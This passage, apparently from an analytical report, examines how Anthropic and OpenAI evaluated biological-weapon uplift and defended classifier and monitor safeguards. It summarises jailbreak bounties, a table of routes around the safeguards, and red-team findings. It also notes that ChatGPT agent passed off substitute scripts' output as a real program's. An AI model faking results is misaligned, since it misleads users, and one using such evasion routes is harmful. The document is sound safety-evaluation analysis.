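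Anthropic's Frontier Red Team measured the model's capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised its report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision. Anthropic had tested versions of the model from several points in training, including helpful-only ones, and the report to the decision-makers included all the scores from every version. If the final version happened to do badly on one test, a dangerous ability was therefore less likely to go unnoticed.

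### What Claude Opus 4 could do

Most of Anthropic's tests could only rule out a capability. If a model fails a task it would have to do to be useful to a weapon-maker, the developer can be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold. If it passes, the developer needs a harder test, usually with human participants.

In one such trial, on planning, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic found the participants through the contracting companies SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

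The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of a group's score to the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The earlier Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to it to rule out ASL-3.

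The caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on each group's average. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced an uplift of about 2.9. However, every participant made at least one critical failure, so none of the plans would have worked as written. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, published in September 2025, also reported that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

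An uplift of 2.53 is hard to interpret outside the trial. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had explained neither its rubric nor the source of its uplift thresholds. They also noted that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative trigger but did not define the term.

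A written plan also leaves out practical laboratory skill. Anthropic had tried to measure this in a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift from Claude, but both groups did surprisingly well. It took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had suggested. The study was too small and its protocols too simple to settle the question, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

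In another set of tests, the model worked alone on two long tasks involved in acquiring a virus, such as designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic developed the tests with Deloitte, Signature Science and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A score below 50% would rule out the ASL-3 capability, and a score above 80% would count as evidence that the model had it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, compared with 55% and 63.5% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded only that the results increased its concern.

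Both scores allowed the model five attempts, which may overstate its value to a novice who could not tell a good attempt from a bad one. For the same reason, Anthropic preferred the average score to the best of many attempts on a different biology test.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but it also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

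Other results showed little or no change. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and below Anthropic's threshold of 27, though the company considered the grading unreliable. No Claude model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 both exceeded the 22.1% that expert virologists average on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of questions about laboratory problems, so the test no longer helped distinguish an ASL-2 model from an ASL-3 one.

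Nearly all this evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

Ho and Berg considered the activation "largely justified". They did not think that existing tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon. They argued that a low score would have been reassuring, but that a high score was ambiguous because the tests omit much of the real work, including getting access to a well-equipped laboratory. They still agreed that Anthropic could not rule out the risk. Other developers had even less evidence. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven companies, lists Anthropic's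 planning trial and no trials for the other six, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes between showing that an AI system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. Anthropic could no longer rely on the first argument for Opus 4, so the release depended on the safeguards. Anthropic made its case in the safeguards report that its policy required, and published a redacted version.

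The policy required measures that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. Anthropic acknowledged that this phrase had more than one reasonable reading. It took the phrase to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and place "significant obstacles" in their path.

Anthropic said it avoided a numerical target because it could not confidently calculate the probability of a catastrophe or the expected damage. The idea that AI could help individuals build such weapons was still uncertain, and there were no solid real-world statistics to support it.

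Anthropic also considered and rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every conceivable route to harm or stop the likely ones with complete reliability. It argued that the policy's requirements for monitoring and rapid repair already allowed for the possibility that some attacks might succeed, and that the burdens of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it believed it had achieved its aim of changing that.

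Anthropic was right that the policy did not require stopping every attack, but the policy's red-teaming criterion required more than a significant obstacle. It called for evidence that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to obtain dangerous help consistently. A defence could be a significant obstacle and still fail against someone with months to work on breaking it.

The rest of the argument depends on Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over a project lasting weeks or months. The company therefore focused on universal jailbreaks that don't degrade the model's answers.

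Anthropic could not say with confidence how likely an attacker was to use the model briefly to produce a good plan and then carry it out alone, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. Its planning trial suggests that they deserved more attention. Participants had at most two days with Opus 4, and their plans scored two and a half times as high as the control group's. A better plan is still far from a working weapon, and the flaws in those plans support Anthropic's view that an attacker would have to return to the model for more help. But Anthropic's case for the stronger safeguards mainly concerned prolonged access, even though the trial that did much to trigger them measured the benefit of brief access.

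### The safeguards and the ways around them

Claude Opus 4 kept its refusal training, and Anthropic added real-time classifiers, which it called central to its ASL-3 deployment protections. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was considering extending them to some of these other weapons. Kaplan told Perrigo that even within biology, the company was targeting the most dangerous uses and did not try to block help with weapons that might kill people but were unlikely to cause a pandemic.

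More powerful classifiers examined conversations afterwards. They were more accurate than the real-time classifiers because they could take longer and use more computation, but they could not stop an answer from reaching the user. Anthropic planned to use them to find jailbreaks and estimate how often attackers got past the real-time classifiers. According to Kaplan, Anthropic also banned users who persistently tried to jailbreak the model.

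Some legitimate customers needed answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic manually checked that these organisations were genuine, had reasonable security and had followed its usage rules. It could then exempt them from certain classifier actions while still monitoring them, and switch the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

Anthropic offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, paying more for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled red-teamer $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. By the launch, participants had found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic said it had patched after paying the finder $25,000. Anthropic also paid threat intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access keys, especially keys belonging to exempt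 customers. It expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but thought a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months.

Anthropic then considered seven ways in which an attacker might still get sustained help.

| Route to sustained help | Why Anthropic expected it to be rare |
|---|---|
| Use an effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Such jailbreaks are hard to discover, and Anthropic expected to notice and fix them quickly |
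| Discover one privately | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online |
| Get a private one from someone else, perhaps on a black market | Every buyer would have to keep it from Anthropic and forgo the bounty, and the purchase could expose the attacker |
| Exploit a trusted customer's exemption | Anthropic vets and monitors these customers and looks for leaked keys |
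| Steal the model's weights | The ASL-3 security controls make theft very difficult for most attackers |
| Use an unguarded copy that a thief has made available | The thief would have to steal the weights and then distribute the copy without Anthropic shutting it down |
| Ask apparently harmless questions whose answers add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block such attempts |

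The last reason in the table is weak because it describes only what Anthropic intended the classifiers to do. Some participants in the prototype's bounty programme had obtained general technical information by asking nearly harmless questions, and a patient attacker might find some of it useful.

Anthropic considered public jailbreaks the most important threat, and for this one it gave a number. It expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less. It cited how hard they are to find, the limited demand for a jailbreak that unlocks only a narrow subject, and its ability to detect and patch them. It did not show how it got from these reasons to the number.

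The estimate makes the claim possible to check. If each public jailbreak lasted five days before Anthropic fixed it, a new one every 25 days would be enough to reach one day in five. A record of how often jailbreaks appeared and how long they lasted could therefore show that the company was too optimistic.

How much protection this offers depends again on how an attacker needs to use the model. Over three months, one day in ten is about nine days, enough time to ask dozens of questions. The interruptions would matter much less to someone who could collect most of the answers in advance than to someone who ran into unexpected problems in the laboratory and could not wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help or who took a route to a weapon that it had not studied, but it thought these cases less likely.

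### What the automated tests could show

Anthropic could learn almost nothing about the new safeguards from undisguised harmful requests, because refusal training already handled most of them. It sent Opus 4 tens of thousands of these requests on many subjects, and the model responded harmlessly to 98.43% without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. The classifiers blocked all the remaining harmful biology answers, but the safeguards report still had to show how they performed on a wider range of biology and against people trying to evade them.

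Anthropic first tested coverage, meaning whether the classifiers detected undisguised dangerous biology. It counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer. They blocked 64.6% of items from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of items from the VCT.

These figures look worse than they are, because both tests leave out the most dangerous information to avoid helping anyone build a weapon, and Anthropic did not expect to block every question. Ho and Berg found that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, while those in the VCT were closer to practical laboratory work. A classifier that blocked all these questions would probably also block many students and virologists. The results show that the classifiers blocked questions across a broad range of sensitive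 biology, but not whether the unblocked third or so included anything that Anthropic should have stopped.

The classifiers also blocked 100% of the material from an internal biology uplift trial. This test was more relevant because the questions came from people trying to plan an attack. The result is good evidence that the classifiers covered the subject Anthropic cared about, but little evidence of whether they would have blocked the questions if those people had deliberately disguised them.

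To test whether the classifiers could catch disguised questions, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions it classed as harmful, producing about 10,000 prompts. As in its earlier automated tests, it removed prompts that a helpful-only model could not answer. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of the remaining cases.

About 30 in every 10,000 attempts still got through. Thirty unrelated successes would be of little use, but thirty from one technique that worked on most of the questions could amount to a universal jailbreak, and the average would be the same in both cases. The test also covered only techniques Anthropic already knew, and the answers came from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Opus 4.

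Another comparison used attacks that people had devised during bounty testing of an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic kept only the attacks that elicited at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, blocked 93.1% of them. The new one blocked 98.3%, reducing the share that got through by about three-quarters.

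The large human trials had not tested the smaller, less strict classifiers that guarded Opus 4, a major gap in the evidence that this comparison partly addressed. The higher score suggests that the new classifiers resisted those attacks at least as well as the earlier system had. But the attackers had been looking for weaknesses in an older system, and nobody had adapted the attacks to the new one.

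Before the launch, participants in a bounty programme attacked the newer classifiers, which were guarding Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic said that this and other red-teaming had revealed several ways to extract relevant information, but that the answers were usually much worse than an unguarded model's and that it had effective fixes for all of these methods. It did not say how many people had taken part or how long they had spent, so readers could not compare the result with those of the earlier trials.

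### A trial with a working jailbreak

The report's appendix describes an experiment on how much a novice gains once someone has broken the safeguards, which block rates do not measure. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology and divided them into three equal groups. Participants had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that automatically applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer.

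Participants with the helpful-only model did significantly better than both other groups. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only internet access. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak greatly reduced the model's usefulness, even though it got past the safeguards.

The result supports Anthropic's emphasis on jailbreaks that preserve the quality of answers. It also shows why counting successful attacks can exaggerate the danger, since a response may contain forbidden information without helping a novice complete the task. But with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems with the model and the tool also disrupted the jailbreak group's work, so Anthropic gave that group an extra day. The company warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade answers as much.

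### Anthropic as judge of its own standard

Outsiders could not assess the whole argument. In the published report, Anthropic said only that the details of its threat modelling, the first criterion in its policy, are internal. It had a good reason not to publish a guide to the most promising biological attacks, but the rest of the report depends on the threat model, including the focus on universal jailbreaks and the decision to set aside brief use of the model. Anthropic also withheld its account of how the safeguards met the standard on other companies' platforms, citing confidentiality.

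The policy required evidence to be specified in advance, so Anthropic listed what it would monitor, such as public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of people working on its bounty. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days. Apart from the estimate of one day in five to ten, the company set few numerical limits that an outsider could use to determine when such a change had occurred. It described possible responses, including stronger classifiers and higher bounties, as examples, not commitments.

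Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic itself, not a regulator, judged whether it had complied with its policy, and that the only penalty for breaking the policy was damage to its reputation. Anthropic argued that it had a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, because it could lose customers if a release were delayed.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing a promise that had become inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It now had a model under ASL-3 protections, but its current policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that the original commitment had included. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic added that the current policy defined capability thresholds for the next level and that the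 company followed a set process for changing the text. Obsolete acknowledged that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but argued that the company should have drawn more attention to it.

AI Lab Watch objected in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers, including Anthropic, published test results but usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. Ho and Berg placed more trust in evaluations by outside bodies, noting that companies had a commercial reason to test too little or understate the danger.

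That incentive affects the two parts of Anthropic's decision differently. The company resolved its doubts about Opus 4's capability in the more expensive direction, accepting safeguards it might not have needed, which makes its caution easier to believe. In judging those safeguards, however, a favourable reading of "robust" allowed it to release its most capable model. Outside scrutiny would have been most valuable for this second judgement, but the external review promised in the policy covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures.

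A later review of a different risk shows what examining the substance of a company's argument can add. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unpublished material to help it assess the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

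## April to August 2025: OpenAI treats its agentic models as High capability in biology

OpenAI, like Anthropic, began running a biology safeguard before its framework required one. In April 2025 it released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached High capability, so OpenAI did not have to write a safeguards report. But OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as it had already said in February in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), and it expected models to cross the threshold soon.

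OpenAI gave both models a "reasoning monitor" that could block answers about biological and chemical threats. OpenAI tested it on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had flagged during about 1,000 hours of work. The monitor would have blocked all but four of them, a recall of 98.7%. OpenAI did not report how many harmless conversations it would also have blocked. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not simulate attackers who try a new approach after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with them.

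On 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. It would train them to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer questions about legitimate but sensitive laboratory work only in general terms, without step-by-step instructions or troubleshooting advice. Its monitors already covered every product that used its frontier models. Running them on models below the threshold, such as o3, had let the company improve the monitors and fix problems in its human review.

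OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient for this work, and that the company needed "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). The April test was far too small to show that. Even if the monitor had caught all 309 conversations, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence only that it missed fewer than about 1% of similar ones. To show a miss rate below one in 100,000, OpenAI would have needed about 300,000 examples without a miss. Heidecke expected people to quickly find whatever the automated systems missed.

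### Small gains and a precautionary decision

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It combined OpenAI's deep research tool with Operator, which controls a web browser, and could also run code. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High capability, the first time it had taken this precaution with a model.

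OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI believed that a series of improvements could take a model past the threshold, even if each one looked minor compared with the previous model. It named no test score that would define the threshold, so the decision depended on judgement.

OpenAI's own tests showed little change. A helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about failed virology experiments. It scored highest among the models OpenAI compared on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the 42% median for scientists with PhDs.

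SecureBio, which had also helped Anthropic test Claude, found a clearer difference. Eight members of its AI group tried the helpful-only version and judged it about as capable as o3, except at finding and combining several sources, where it was better. On ten hard questions from a test called World-Class Biology, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had chosen questions that needed a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong, so the result shows where browsing helped but doesn't measure the model's overall improvement in biology. ChatGPT agent also failed on 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed.

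Two virologists from SecureBio then questioned the model for about ten hours. Its citations were more accurate than earlier models', which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also handle background research, experimental design and protocols in a single request. However, when the model could not install or run a protein design program, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the program's.

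OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skills and good judgement, since the model made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI reported no trial in which novices worked with an unguarded model, although its threshold concerned novices.

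Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision in a post quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). He admitted that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. AI Lab Watch agreed that the danger was plausible and asked why OpenAI had not acted sooner. It noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful uplift.

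### How the safeguards work

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity specialists to develop its threat model, which covers both the novices named in the High threshold and experts who want help with a known biological threat. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of help, and concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. It also wrote a taxonomy of biological content and used it to train the main model and build the monitors.

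| Category | What it covers | How OpenAI trained the model to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances work on a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or medicine | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work | Answer in general terms |

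OpenAI supplemented this training with a two-stage monitoring system. A fast topical classifier first checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, the reasoning monitor determines which category of the taxonomy, if any, the model's response belongs to, and whether the user may see it. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to run a reasoning model on conversations unrelated to biology.

The two monitors cover all ChatGPT agent traffic. In each turn of a conversation, they scan the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools, and its final output. Scanning tool calls matters because an agent may search websites and run code for some time before it writes an answer. OpenAI acknowledged that users could sometimes glimpse forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, or in the record of its actions, before the system blocked the final answer. The company thought these glimpses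 were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm.

OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, can ban the user, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. OpenAI tries to detect banned users who return under other accounts. It set up a bug bounty to find weaknesses after launch, in which selected researchers try to complete a series of steps with a single jailbreak. A response team investigates any jailbreak found through the bounty, social media or ordinary traffic, and patches the monitors or recommends retraining the model.

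OpenAI was building a trusted access programme for scientists whose work falls into the high-risk dual-use category. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block help with weaponisation. OpenAI later extended the idea to a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it offered to sponsor access for trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness.

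OpenAI's framework listed refusal training and blocking by auxiliary models under separate claims. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI claimed that the trained model and the monitors were robust together, so it did not have to show that the main model could resist a determined attacker without the monitors.

### Testing the model and monitors separately

OpenAI measured how often training alone led its models to respond safely. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, the main model responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. On a filtered set of risky prompts that resembled real traffic, the rates were 96.9% and 90.5%. The main model still responded unsafely to about one in eight of the experts' prompts, and OpenAI presented the remaining unsafe responses as the ones its other safeguards were meant to handle.

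OpenAI tested the topical classifier on a representative sample of ordinary traffic, using synthetic labels to identify the biology. The classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. Low precision does little harm at this stage, because a gardening message mistaken for biology only goes to the reasoning monitor for another check. A miss is more serious, because the monitor never examines the message.

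The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous items (its recall), and 64.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). The recall was well below the 98.7% that OpenAI had reported in April, but the July test was deliberately harder. It included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each example by hand.

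The monitor would probably do better on more typical dangerous requests. But the test did not measure how the whole system would perform against attackers. Multiplying the two monitors' recall figures would not measure this either, because OpenAI tested them on different material. The company said it had favoured recall over precision and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

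### What the red-teamers found

Sixteen experienced red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs attacked ChatGPT agent while early versions of the monitors were running. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

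OpenAI said that it had either patched each of the 16 or decided, after a manual review, that its policy allowed the content. It did not report how many of the 16 were real failures, how long the experts had worked, or how many attempts they had made.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. It first tested o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The test was more demanding than a public bounty because OpenAI had shown the institute its content policy and the monitors' chains of thought, which ordinary attackers could not see. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to send the institute the updated system, but it published no retest results at launch.

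FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the system for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some of the defences but not all. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, a "potential single point of failure" if an attacker compromised the monitoring. FAR.AI still thought monitoring the reasoning was better than monitoring only the final output, because the monitor could then take the model's intent into account. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

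OpenAI also sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement system. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This was a useful check that the process worked, but people who attack a model all day are easier to notice than someone who spreads questions over several months and accounts.

### Why the novice quiz could not rule out uplift

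In its last major test, OpenAI measured how much ChatGPT agent helped novices when its safeguards were in place. It first tried the method on red-teamers without a biosafety background, then recruited contractors trained in science or engineering fields other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent. They then took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and one with ChatGPT agent. Each quiz required 10 to 15 long answers about producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin.

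| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6. Its test for an effect greater than 0.6 gave p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values this high suggest that the effect was smaller than 0.6, though they don't show that it was zero.

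If the two groups were independent samples, the published averages and margins for abrin are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15. A 15-point gain would be a one-third improvement over people who had only search engines. For anthrax, the range is from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11. OpenAI could fairly say that the guarded system had not transformed novices' answers, but the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

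The quiz also lasted only an hour, whereas OpenAI's threat model concerned people who would persist for weeks or months. OpenAI nevertheless cited it as evidence that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous help from harmless-looking answers collected over many sessions, which a one-hour quiz cannot test. OpenAI described the exercise as an imperfect proxy for real conditions, but said it provided "some additional reassurance".

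### Two outside assessments

OpenAI's approach impressed the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a senior technical consultant there, praised the company for acting without waiting for definitive evidence of danger and for publishing detailed results from outside testers. But she thought the real test would come in the months after launch, and asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker.

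AI Lab Watch was more sceptical. It judged that OpenAI had shown that its safeguards were moderately robust, and considered the overall case about as good as those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It thought the weakest assumption was that users would be unable to keep jailbreaking the system, because it expected banned users to open new accounts. It also complained that OpenAI had not clearly stated whether its protection against model theft met the High security standard, which the framework also required.

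Teran gave more weight to OpenAI's willingness to act early, while AI Lab Watch gave more weight to whether the safeguards would hold. The published evidence is stronger on OpenAI's willingness to act early than on the safeguards, because the successful attacks all came before the final patches and OpenAI released no comparable results for the system it launched.

### GPT-5 and the models that followed

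Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, and said it was still "on the cusp". This time, its main reason for the designation was to prepare the organisation for future updates that might be more capable.

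SecureBio found that gpt-5-thinking was about as capable in biology as o3. On its Virology Capabilities Test, for example, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, compared with 22.6% for human experts. OpenAI had placed o3 below High in April, but it became more cautious and treated gpt-5-thinking as High in August, without having measured a clear jump in what its models could do.

OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors for gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version without repeating the separate tests of the monitors. It changed the main model's training from mainly teaching it to accept or refuse requests to "safe completions", which reward the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. On the experts' difficult prompts, gpt-5-thinking responded safely 92.1% of the time without the monitors, compared with 82.9% for o3.

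GPT-5 was also the first High-capability model that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build products with the model. OpenAI might see only the developer's account, even if thousands of people used the product, so it introduced an identifier that developers could attach to each user. OpenAI could then review or ban individual users. It could also withhold an answer until the monitor had checked it, and ask developers for identity or payment information.

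Nineteen red-teamers with PhDs in biological fields spent about 380 hours over ten days testing this new route and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon, and it said the monitor would have blocked all three. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreak reports, a rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI attributed the other two to grading errors. OpenAI tested the monitor only on attacks that people had already written, as it had in the April test of o3.

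More persistent testers had more success against the safeguards. In 80 hours, FAR.AI found a possible way past the monitoring system, but it made the model's answers much worse. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable. The monitor flagged the output from most of them, but one got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned, so its case for the release depended partly on catching attackers before they had a working jailbreak.

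OpenAI soon extended the High designation to models with little connection to biology. On 15 September, its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) introduced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding agents. The model's extra training emphasised human-like coding style, but OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5-Codex System Card*. The practice was routine by February 2026, when the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) stated that OpenAI was treating its newest coding model as High in biology "like other recent models", with the safeguards it used for the rest of the GPT-5 family.

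## Why classifiers were easier to evidence than robustness training

Anthropic and OpenAI both relied heavily on classifiers, although neither company's policy required them. One plausible reason is that classifiers made the required evidence easier to produce.

The fact that classifiers were easier to evidence than robustness training does not show that they protect people better. One developer might train a model that almost nobody can misuse but have no convincing way to show it, while another might publish detailed error rates for a classifier that a skilled attacker can get past in a week.

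A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes two arguments a developer can make about a capable model: a control argument, that safeguards prevent the system from doing the harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that the system could do the harm but will consistently behave well. A developer that relies on its main model's training is closer to the trustworthiness argument, and consistent good behavior is hard to demonstrate when attackers are looking for exceptions.

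### The record of training-based robustness

By 2024, researchers were breaking refusal-trained models with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the prompt based on how a particular model responds. Anthropic cited a 2024 paper on these attacks, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* by Andriushchenko and colleagues, when it wrote in May 2025 that many highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known and could get around the refusals of most AI models at the time.

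In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) traced part of the weakness to refusal training, which they said teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an answer dangerous. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a material used in fireworks. It refused the one that sounded like a plan and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

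OpenAI had already trained o3 to reason about written safety rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment. OpenAI gives a model the rules and a request, then records its reasoning and answer. It removes examples with unsafe answers and trains the model on the rest without showing it the rules, so that the model learns to apply them from memory. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for good responses. On hard biology prompts written by expert red-teamers, o3 still responded unsafely about one time in six.

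For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the reasoning about rules but changed the reward. Under the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Safe completions instead score the answer itself:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

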